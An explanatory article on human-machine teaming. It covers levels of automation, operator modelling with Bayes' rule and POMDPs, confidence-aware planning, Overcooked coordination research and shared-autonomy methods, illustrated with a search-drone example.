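# Human-machine teaming for autonomous systems: unpredictable operators, changing objectives and trust

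## What is human-machine teaming?

Human-machine teaming is the joint work of a person and a machine that can choose some of its own actions, such as a search drone, an assistive robot arm, an automated car or a software agent. Researchers also call it human-autonomy teaming or human-AI teaming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication, and surveys its use in defence, healthcare and industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a US military vision in which intelligent machines are trusted partners to their operators as well as tools.

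An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions towards an objective without step-by-step commands. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or shares control of the machine during the task. The objective is what the operator wants achieved, including any limits on how the machine may achieve it. For example, the objective might be to find a missing walker while staying away from power lines.

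An operator and a drone are searching for a missing walker. The drone can search a north ridge or a south valley, but not both at once. It can fly a search pattern without help, and its thermal camera picks up heat that the operator could never see from the road. The operator knows things the drone has no direct access to, such as what the walker's family said on the phone, so the drone cannot tell for certain which area the operator wants searched first. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experimental studies, including a similar one in which a person controls or watches a drone, rescues hostages and makes the final decision, while the AI navigates, detects hostages and marks them on a map.

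### Automation, autonomy and mutual dependence

Automation is the older and broader idea. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. An aircraft autopilot fits that definition, but it is not usually considered a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that a pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. They suggest that the same pilot would recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can check, while the drone has to respond to circumstances that nobody listed beforehand.

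According to Lyons and colleagues, an automated system works within the conditions its designers programmed, while an autonomous system can respond to situations outside the design and has some power to direct its own actions. They also concede that machines are deterministic, so the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder", which is an awkward basis for a definition.

Mutual dependence is a firmer criterion for teaming. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) borrows a definition from the psychology of human teams, in which a team is two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. With plain automation, the dependence is mostly one-way. Once the pilot has set the heading, the autopilot needs little more from the pilot. In the drone search, the drone needs the operator's knowledge to pick the right area, and the operator needs the drone's camera and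 reports to know whether the choice was good.

Hughes and Habli take four forms of dependence from the psychological literature. In pooled work, members contribute separately, without interacting. In sequential work, one member has to finish before the next can start. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, everyone acts together as a unit. The drone search is reciprocal because the operator steers the drone towards the valley, the drone reports a heat source, and the operator redirects it. Hughes and Habli found no pooled work among the 54 studies, as one would expect if a team is defined by its members' dependence on each other.

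Designers can turn the dependence between teammates into requirements for the machine. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports an influential set of requirements from Johnson and colleagues, in which the machine has to be observable (its partners can see what it is doing), predictable (they can anticipate what it will do next) and directable (they can change its course). A drone that shows its position but not its planned route is observable but not predictable.

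### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether a machine that meets those requirements should be called a "teammate". *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues for caution. It says that engineers call any collection of people and robots a "team", whether or not its members depend on one another or share an identity as a team. It also argues that machines are not persons and cannot recognise persons. Machines have nothing to lose, so only the person bears the harm when the work goes wrong. In human teams, the members share that risk, and it is a large part of what trust is about.

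Evidence about how people behave supports the other side. The same paper describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a human or an autonomous system, framed as either a teammate to collaborate with or a tool to direct. Participants in the teammate condition sent significantly more messages about the task, and they sent as many of these to the machine as to the human. Walliser and colleagues conclude that the interaction is fundamentally social. The result seems more mixed, since the framing changed how participants behaved, but they sent acknowledgments and messages about performance only when the partner was human.

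Usage in the research literature does not settle the matter either. The largest group in Hughes and Habli's review, 18 of the 54 studies, consists of one AI that gives a recommendation to one human, who then decides. This is hard to distinguish from an ordinary decision-support tool. The AI advised others in 32 of the 54 studies and managed others in two. Findings from that work may not apply to a machine that flies off and acts, and Hughes and Habli doubt that insights transfer between team types. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* also notes that describing an AI as a teammate does not establish that the combination will perform well. Designers have to manage the dependence whether the machine is called a teammate or a tool.

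### Levels and functions of automation

The best-known way of laying out how much the machine should do is a ten-level scale that comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied underwater jobs alone, so people had to decide how to divide the work between person and computer. The table lightly paraphrases the wording of the scale that later became standard and adds the drone.

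| Level | What the machine does | The search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator flies it by hand |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It displays every possible search route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It displays the three best routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the valley |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | It flies to the valley after a "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It leaves in ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
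| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It flies to the valley and reports the move |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | It answers if the operator asks where it is |
| 9 | Acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the operator | It reports only what its software rates as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the operator | It searches where its software selects |

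A drone might gather images entirely by itself and still wait for permission before every turn, so a single number can't adequately describe its level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. The search drone could have a high level for acquiring (it points its own camera), analysing (it flags heat sources) and acting (it flies the route), but a low level for deciding (the operator chooses ridge or valley). Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. For example, an operator who no longer flies the drone has to monitor it.

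These scales describe a design but are much weaker at predicting what operators will do with it. In an exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can conflict with real-life observations.

The approach is still used, though, and has spread to software. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for programming work and maps them onto Sheridan and Verplank's ten. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the risks of AI agents (software that carries out tasks by taking its own actions). It traces its origins to the same ten-level scale but adopts a newer one from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades agents by whether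 the user acts as an operator (directing everything), a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. That paper's most useful point is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Similarly, the same drone, with the same camera and software, could be sold at level 5 or level 7 of the ten-level scale.

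### In, on and out of the loop

Military and policy writing usually reduces the scale to three phrases. A human is in the loop when the machine needs the operator's approval to act, on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the operator watches and can step in, and out of the loop when the operator has no chance to intervene. Level 5 puts the operator in the loop, level 6 puts the operator on the loop with a veto, and level 10 puts the operator out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 could be on or out of the loop, depending on whether the operator finds out in time to stop or reverse the action, which the scale does not specify.

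The phrases apply to individual decisions rather than to whole machines. The drone's operator might be on the loop for the flight path and in the loop for any descent near people. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the approver comes closest to a human in the loop, though the agent seeks approval only in the risky situations specified for it. The observer comes closest to a human on the loop.

None of the phrases guarantees much about the quality of the oversight. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", which fairly describes many people on the loop. An operator in the loop who approves every request without reading it does not have meaningful human control, which requires that the machine respond to relevant human reasons and that a competent person can answer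 for the outcome.

### Belief, Bayes' rule and the POMDP

The drone cannot observe whether the operator wants the ridge or the valley, but its software can hold a belief, meaning a probability for each possibility. For example, the belief might start at 0.6 for the ridge and 0.4 for the valley, and the operator might then nudge the control stick south.

How much this should shift the belief depends on the operator model, which is the machine's prediction of what the operator will do. For example, the model might give an operator who wants the valley a 0.8 chance of nudging south, and one who wants the ridge a 0.2 chance, because that operator might slip or correct for wind. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observation under that possibility, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

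- Valley: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- Ridge: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- New belief in the valley: 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

Applying the same rule to a second nudge south raises the probability to about 0.91. This assumes that the two nudges are independent given the objective, which fails if the operator has misread the map and so nudges the wrong way both times.

The standard framework for turning a belief into a decision is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To set one up, a designer specifies the possible states of the situation, the actions open to the machine, how each action changes the state, what observations each state tends to produce, and a reward for good outcomes. "Markov" means the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. "Partially observable" means the machine cannot observe the state directly and has to work from a belief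 about it. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

For the drone, let searching the right area first be worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. It can also ask the operator, who answers truthfully, at a cost of 1 point for the delay. After one nudge, flying south is worth 7.3 points on average and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the drone should ask. After two nudges flying south is worth 9.1, and it should go. The switch comes at a belief of 0.9. Nobody programmed a rule about when to ask questions; it follows from the rewards and the uncertainty. (A full POMDP would look further ahead, and would also weigh hovering for a moment to see what the operator does next.)

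### Where the difficulties come from

The calculation looks tidy because it took for granted several things that real operations do not supply.

It assumed a good operator model. If strong wind makes this operator's nudges equally likely to go either way, a nudge south carries no information and the belief should have stayed at 0.4. Operators are hard to predict in this way. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether an operator switches it on or off, but that these factors interact, and that individuals differ so much that prediction is difficult.

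The objective also stayed the same. Suppose that after two nudges south, a ranger radios in a sighting on the ridge and the operator nudges north. Bayes' rule, applied as before, lowers the belief in the valley only to 0.73, because the software still counts the old nudges as evidence even though the operator has dropped that objective. Such changes are not rare. Lyons and colleagues note that human-autonomy teams may be most necessary in open-ended missions, where planners cannot specify everything in advance.

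Trust is the operator's attitude that the machine will help achieve the objective under uncertainty. It differs from reliance, which is the observable behaviour of letting the machine act, and an operator can have one without the other. In one study that Lyons and colleagues cite, participants complied twice as often with a drone's route planner when they could see why it proposed a new route, and an earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared. An operator who relies on the drone too much may miss its errors, while one who relies on it too little flies by hand and wastes its capabilities. This is why researchers are interested in calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do in the current situation. The machine can also rely too much or too little on the operator. A drone that obeys every nudge will also obey mistaken ones, and one that discounts nudges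 whenever they conflict with its own estimate will eventually override an operator who was right.

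## How can a machine plan around an operator it cannot predict?

The search drone's operator model gave an operator who wants the valley a 0.8 chance of nudging south, so the drone treated a nudge south as evidence for the valley. Real operators depart from any such model, and not always by mistake. During the task, the drone's software can check how well the model predicts the operator's actions and plan more cautiously when its predictions are poor. Developers can also train a machine beforehand with many different partners, so that fewer operators behave in ways its training never covered.

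### Why operators are hard to predict

Some surprises are errors, such as when an operator pushes the stick the wrong way or misreads the map and steers towards the wrong hillside. Fatigue and workload make errors more common and build up over a shift, so a model that fits a rested operator in the morning may fit poorly by evening. A busy operator may also stop correcting the drone's small mistakes, and software that treats silence as approval would then be wrong.

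Operators can also differ from one another even when each is consistent. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes differences in skill from differences in convention. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass easily if both keep left or both keep right. A machine that has learned only one of these conventions will keep getting in the way of people who use the other.

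An operator who is neither tired nor mistaken may still follow a strategy that the designer never considered. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cooking game in which a player who disliked onions picked up only tomatoes. The AI partner ignored these moves, and the pair produced worthless soups of mixed onion and tomato.

Finally, the operator may have information that the machine lacks. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who walks around a coffee spill that is missing from a robot's map. The robot predicts that the person will take the shortest path, so the detour looks irrational. The drone's operator might likewise steer off the direct route to the valley because a farmer has just phoned about a power line missing from the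 drone's map.

An operator's surprising action can be useful evidence. If a tired operator's hand slips, the software should average over several nudges to smooth out the slip, but if the operator is steering around a power line, averaging discards the nudge that mattered. A single nudge seldom reveals which of these has happened, but it does show that the prediction was wrong, and the software can act on that alone.

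### The Boltzmann model

The usual way to predict an imperfect operator is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so with two actions A and B:

P(A) = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

An action's value is the software's estimate of how well the action serves the operator's objective. The number β (beta) sets how strongly value affects the prediction. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the predicted probability of the highest-value action approaches 1. The drone's original operator model gave the right nudge a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2. If the right nudge has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, those probabilities correspond to a β of about 1.4.

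Fisac and colleagues treat β as confidence in the robot's model of the person. Researchers traditionally call it the rationality coefficient, which suggests that a low value describes a confused person. But the person walking around the spill is behaving sensibly, and the robot's model is missing something. The confidence interpretation suits human-machine teaming better, because an operator whose actions seem irrational under the model may have information the model lacks.

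Suppose the drone's software assumes the valley is the operator's objective, so that a nudge south is worth 1 and a nudge north is worth 0. It assigns a probability of 0.5 each to β = 3 (the model predicts well) and β = 0 (the model predicts nothing). The chance of a nudge north is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047, under β = 3 and 0.5 under β = 0. The operator then nudges north.

- β = 3: 0.5 × 0.047 ≈ 0.024
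- β = 0: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- New probability that β = 3: 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.25) ≈ 0.09

One surprising action has cut the probability of the good model from 0.50 to about 0.09, so the software's predictions should become less certain. Before the surprise, it gave the next nudge a 0.73 chance of going south. Now it gives 0.54, close to a coin toss. A sensible plan at this point allows for either outcome.

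The probability of β = 3 recovers more slowly than it falls. The nudge north divided the odds on β = 3 by more than ten, while each expected nudge south multiplies them by only about 1.9. The operator has to make four expected nudges in a row before the probability is back above one half.

A low β is a crude way to represent doubt, though, because it spreads probability evenly over every action. It also falls in the same way whether the operator is exhausted or has just heard about a power line. The nudge north might also mean that the operator now wants the ridge. Fisac and colleagues allow for this with software that maintains a joint belief about β and the objective, although inferring a change of objective has its own problems.

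### Confidence-aware planning

Fisac and colleagues built this idea into a planner for a small quadcopter that must cross a room while a person walks around in it. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the quadcopter can't rely on dodging at the last moment. The planner repeats the following cycle.

1. The software measures the person's latest movement and works out how probable it was under each of about ten values of β.
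2. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each value. The software then shifts the result slightly back towards an even spread, which makes older observations count for less.
3. Using the updated probabilities, the software predicts where the person might be at each future moment. High confidence gives a narrow band leading to the person's presumed goal, and low confidence gives a wide cloud.
4. The planner searches for an efficient path and rejects any point on it where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It includes a margin for how far wind and inertia could carry the quadcopter off its planned path.
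5. The quadcopter starts along the path, and the cycle begins again with the next measurement.

Engineers compute the margin for wind and inertia in advance as a worst-case bound, but the prediction about the person is only a probability, and it depends on the model used. The planner also estimates the risk of a whole path from its riskiest single moment. Fisac and colleagues concede that this tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on constant replanning to catch it as it grows.

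To test the planner, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a version of the software that inferred β as it went with one that fixed β at 10 (constant high confidence in its predictions) and one that fixed β at 0.05 (constant low confidence). When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and also reached its destination sooner than the other two. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β was several seconds faster.

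The always-confident version predictably flew too close to people avoiding the spill. More surprisingly, the always-doubtful version also came closer than the adaptive one. One possible reason is the 1% rule. The room in the example is 3.66 metres square, and the planner keeps the person out of a square 0.3 metres across, centred on the quadcopter. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of their being in that square is about 0.7%, which is under the 1% limit before adding the margin for wind and inertia. A planner using this prediction might therefore choose a path straight through the person, so making the prediction less certain doesn't automatically make the machine more careful.

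The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the planner is designed as if people never do. That may be acceptable for a small drone flying past a pedestrian, but an operator using a control stick reacts to the machine all the time.

### Updating safety guarantees during the task

Another approach replaces the probabilities with a boundary. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies it to an automated car approaching a junction. The software computes every position another driver could reach within three seconds, given a range of possible steering and acceleration, and the car has to stay out of that region. When confidence in the predictions falls, the range of steering and acceleration widens and the region grows. Lower confidence therefore can't make a dangerous path look acceptable, as it can under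 a 1% rule.

Such a region takes too long to compute while the car is driving, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a neural network in advance on a family of regions covering different starting speeds and ranges of action. On the road, the software looks up the region that fits the current level of confidence, which takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

They simulated two cases with recorded traffic, using an existing neural network to predict what the other driver would do. In both, the automated car approached the junction at 21 metres per second. In the first, another driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the confidence estimate, the car detected a possible collision 52.46 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10.49 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. In the second, another driver failed to yield at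 a stop sign, and the car detected the danger 47.8 metres before the line with the estimate and 5.83 metres before it without. At that speed the car needs about 22 metres to stop under maximum braking, so without the estimate it could not have avoided either crash by braking alone.

Two simulated junctions are weak evidence, especially since Nakamura and Bansal picked them as rare situations in which the predictor would do badly. They also tuned the lowest permitted confidence by hand until the car behaved safely in these same two cases. The guarantee covers only actions inside the assumed range, so a driver who acts well outside it can still hit the car. At full confidence, this range covers only the middle 7.5% of the predicted probability for each control, although the region is larger than that figure suggests because the most extreme of those actions are allowed for three seconds.

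### The cost of caution

A machine that always prepares for anything its operator might do may have nowhere left to go, because a person can do so many things in three seconds. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Fisac and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between safety and liveness (the machine's ability to get on with its task), and leave designers or operators to decide what probability of collision is acceptable.

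The search drone can freeze in this way even when there is no risk of collision. Suppose its belief is evenly split between ridge and valley, and that flying to the valley becomes better than asking once the belief in the valley reaches 0.9. If β is known to be 3, one nudge south raises that belief to 0.95. After the surprise in the example above, the software assigns a probability of only 0.54 to a southward nudge from an operator who wants the valley. If its confidence stayed at that level, the operator would have to nudge south fourteen times to reach 0.9, and most operators would have taken over the controls by then. Software that keeps updating β would recover sooner, because a run of consistent nudges is evidence that the operator is predictable.

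The drone can also resolve the deadlock by asking the operator, for a one-point penalty. This works well if surprises are rare, but asking after every odd nudge adds to the workload that may have caused the nudges.

How quickly confidence recovers is also a design choice. In their U-turn case, Nakamura and Bansal tried different settings for the lowest permitted confidence. Confidence fell just as sharply under all of them, but it took longer to recover under higher settings. Until it recovers, the car keeps driving as though the other driver might do almost anything.

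All these methods limit the damage when a prediction fails, but they do little to improve the next one. To predict better, the machine needs to have learned from a wider range of people, or from something that can stand in for them.

### Overcooked and the failure of self-play

In the late 2010s, AI agents were beating expert players at Go and StarCraft after training largely against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether self-play would also produce good partners. They had a theoretical reason to doubt it, because an unexpected human mistake leaves the agent better off than it planned for in a competitive game but hurts both players in a cooperative one. In their illustration, a competitive agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human blunders, while a cooperative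 agent expects 8 and gets 1.

They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20. The researchers designed five kitchens with different coordination problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and another separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone.

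Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each kitchen and trained a simple model to imitate them. They then trained one agent to work with this model. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a small population whose members practised with one another. Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent.

The agent that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher with real people than either of the others. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation and depended somewhat on which games were counted. The researchers removed 41 games before the main analysis, including many in which people ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do.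 With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense for measuring cooperation, but real operators also test the limits of their machines.

The self-play agents failed because they had learned habits that worked only with copies of themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone moving in one particular direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

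However, using a human model did not always help. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that computed its moves from a model of its partner. In simulation, it did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but when the model differed slightly, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The planner treated its model as certain and could not detect that its predictions were failing, which is the same weakness that confidence-aware planning addresses.

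### Training with varied partners

Recording people is slow and expensive, so in 2021 Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners instead, in a method they called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, another halfway to its final score and a third at the end, which gave them beginners, average players and experts without extra training. They then froze these copies and trained a new agent to work with all of them. Since the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

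In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than agents trained with copies of themselves, with a population of agents that learned together, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, much as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got "stuck".

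Training with beginners mattered most, because an agent that has worked only with experts does not learn how to work with a novice. With a simulated human partner, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game. When Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier, less skilled copies and trained the agent only with experts, the average fell to 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, it fell from 8.6 to 1.0.

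This result doesn't show that human data is useless, because the rival agent had few human games to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people for each kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues. Fictitious co-play also assumes that the objective is fixed and known. It varies how partners pursue the objective but not what they prefer, which is why the agent trained with it ruined the tomato soup in the 2023 example.

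Later work tried to cover more of the ways people play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners chosen to follow different conventions and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. These people followed several conventions. The agent was the only one tested that beat 3.25, the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

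### Varying the kitchen as well

All these agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested, but a search drone can rarely be trained on the hillside where somebody goes missing. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore went back to self-play, training the agent only with itself, but constantly changed the kitchen using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. The results largely supported a 2019 suggestion by Carroll and colleagues that training in many kitchens might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating.

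Jha and colleagues tested their agent with 80 people in two kitchens it had never encountered. It scored higher than a fictitious co-play agent but lower than E3T, a method that adds randomness to the partner during training and learns to predict the partner's actions. Both of those agents had trained in the test kitchens. People rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. The advantage over E3T in the ratings was statistically significant for a version of the new agent that had some extra practice in the test kitchen. In 100 new kitchens with AI partners, both E3T and fictitious co-play scored zero.

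The split between score and ratings makes it hard to judge a partner by a single measure. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent gave way to people even when they were playing badly, which lowered the score. An operator might reasonably prefer an agent that gives way, but in a search for a missing walker, going along with the operator's mistakes could delay the rescue.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that self-play agents did badly with new partners in *Overcooked* mostly because they met situations they had not seen in training, and much less because coordination itself was difficult. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. If this explanation is right, *Overcooked* is a poor test of coordination, as *OvercookedV2* concludes, and some of the benefit of training with varied partners came simply from exposing the agent to more situations.

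But training in varied kitchens only partly replaces training with varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simpler game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar goal locations, an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as one trained with varied partners in varied settings. Self-play agents had formed private conventions about which goal to choose, even though the goals moved around.

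The new method first trains several agents by self-play across many kitchens and keeps early, middle and late copies of each, as in fictitious co-play. It then trains another agent with all these copies, also across many kitchens. This agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without predicting what its partner is about to do. In the main study, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens that the new agent had never encountered. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents. But the study left out E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agent a year earlier, so it doesn't show which method scores best with people.

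From the agent's internal activity, Zhang and colleagues could also estimate whether an AI partner was an early, middle or late copy, and the estimate improved as the game went on. For human partners, the estimate loosely matched how much experience they reported having with *Overcooked*. The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. With a skilled partner, it put an onion in the nearest pot, where the partner could be expected to add the next one. With a beginner, it went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The agent's picture of its partner is much richer than a single β that rises and falls, but it is still a broad estimate of skill. Zhang and colleagues note that it does not capture what a particular partner intends to do.

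Training an agent with more varied partners does not reliably improve teamwork. By one measure of behavioural variety, Zhang and colleagues' training partners were no more varied than those used in fictitious co-play, and less varied than those trained by the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. Zhang and colleagues' agent still scored higher with people than the agents from both other methods. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered its scores with AI partners, which suggests that what an agent has to learn about its partners matters as well as how many kinds of partner it meets.

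People remain harder for machines to work with than other agents are. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with several methods generally scored lower when paired with 40 human players than with other AI partners. The paper attributes this to the players' varying experience with the game. Total scores can also hide changes in how people work with the machine. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), scores with an AI partner stayed level over repeated games, but each partner's share of the dish deliveries changed, which is one sign that operators change in response to the machine.

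*Overcooked* also leaves out one of the main reasons operators surprise machines, which is that they know things the machine does not. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information like a phone call from the walker's family. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) comes closer to the drone's situation with a burrito-making game in which players see only the area around them. In that game, a partner who suddenly turns back may be making a mistake, or may have noticed an ingredient that the agent cannot see.

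## What happens when the operator changes the objective mid-task?

Even a predictable operator can cause a drone's software to infer the wrong objective by changing the objective mid-task. For example, the operator might nudge the drone north to search a ridge, then south to search a valley. Each nudge fits the operator's objective at the time, but software that assumes a fixed objective still counts the old nudges as evidence. The more clearly those nudges indicated the old objective, the longer the software takes to switch to the new one.

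### New objectives, added constraints, corrections and slips

If the operator nudges the drone north for a while and then south, the change has at least four possible explanations.

| What happened | Example | What the drone should do |
|---|---|---|
| New objective | A ranger reports a sighting in the valley | Drop the ridge search and go to the valley |
| Added constraint | The operator learns of a power line across the ridge | Keep searching the ridge, but replan the route around the line |
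| Correction | The operator misread the map and meant the valley all along | Go to the valley, and recheck anything that relied on the mistake |
| Slip | The operator's sleeve caught the stick | Carry on with the ridge search |

An operator might nudge the system north toward a ridge several times, then nudge it south. If the operator has a new objective, the nudges north were accurate when made but no longer apply. If the operator is correcting earlier input, the nudges north were wrong from the start. If the nudge south was a slip, the software should discard it and keep the nudges north. If the operator has added a constraint, the software should keep both, because the operator still wants to reach the ridge and the nudge south is a detour.

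The type of change also determines what to do with work already done. If the operator switches to the valley halfway through the ridge search, the drone should keep its record of the ground covered, because the sighting may turn out to be false. A correction can make finished work unreliable. If the software has been scanning images for a blue jacket and the operator then says the jacket is red, the software should rescan the stored images, but the drone doesn't need to fly over the ridge again. After an added constraint, the finished part of the search usually remains valid, but the drone still has to check its current position as well as its planned route, since it may already be too close to the power line.

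A spoken message can often show which of the four has happened. So can the duration of the operator's input, because an operator usually reverses a slip within moments but keeps pushing towards a new objective. Until the change is clear, the drone should prefer actions that it can easily undo, such as slowing down or hovering. How long it should wait depends on how its software infers the objective.

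### Hindsight optimisation

Much of the research on inferring objectives comes from shared autonomy, in which operator input and machine decisions together determine how the machine moves. In a typical example, a robot arm helps a person with a disability eat. The person steers with a joystick, and the software infers which piece of food they want and helps the arm reach it.

In the older approach, the robot arm gives no assistance until the software predicts one goal with enough confidence. In a feeding experiment reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), a system of this kind took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach that confidence, and it helped for only 31% of the time. The paper's alternative starts helping immediately, with movements that are useful for several goals at once.

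The software models the task as a POMDP in which only the person's goal is hidden. It repeats three steps up to 50 times a second.

1. It takes the latest joystick input and works out how probable that input would be for each goal, using a close relative of the Boltzmann model.
2. Bayes' rule updates the belief over goals.
3. For each possible movement, the software estimates the remaining cost of the task if each goal were the true one, and averages these costs using the belief as weights. The arm makes the movement with the lowest average.

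Suppose the drone takes off from a road, the ridge is 3 kilometres east and 1 kilometre north, and the valley is 3 kilometres east and 1 kilometre south. The belief is evenly split between the two. If the drone flies 1 kilometre straight towards the ridge, it will have 2.16 kilometres left if the operator wants the ridge and 2.44 if they want the valley, an average of 2.30. If it flies 1 kilometre due east, it will have 2.24 kilometres left in either case. Flying east is therefore better, even though neither destination is due east. Flying towards the ridge becomes the better of the two options once the belief in the ridge passes about 0.73.

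The third step is an approximation, because solving the full POMDP would take too long. The software plans as though it will learn the true goal immediately after the next movement, hence the name "hindsight optimisation". Gathering information therefore has no value in the calculation. The drone that asked its operator a question for a one-point penalty would never ask under this method, which assumes that the answer is about to arrive without the penalty. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because a person with a joystick supplies information all the time, and because earlier work suggests that people find constant questions frustrating.

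The software also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the operator's goal. If the drone drifts north because the software is helping it towards the ridge, and the software counts that drift as the operator's choice, it will assign a higher probability to the ridge without any new evidence. Javdani and colleagues therefore update the belief about the goal from the operator's inputs alone.

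Hindsight optimisation was tested with two robot arms. Ten people picked up objects from a table, and they were faster and used the joystick less than with the older approach. But they felt less in control, and tended to prefer the older approach, though not to a statistically significant degree. One complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, 23 people tried to spear a chosen piece of food. They succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with either the older approach or the joystick alone, and they preferred it.

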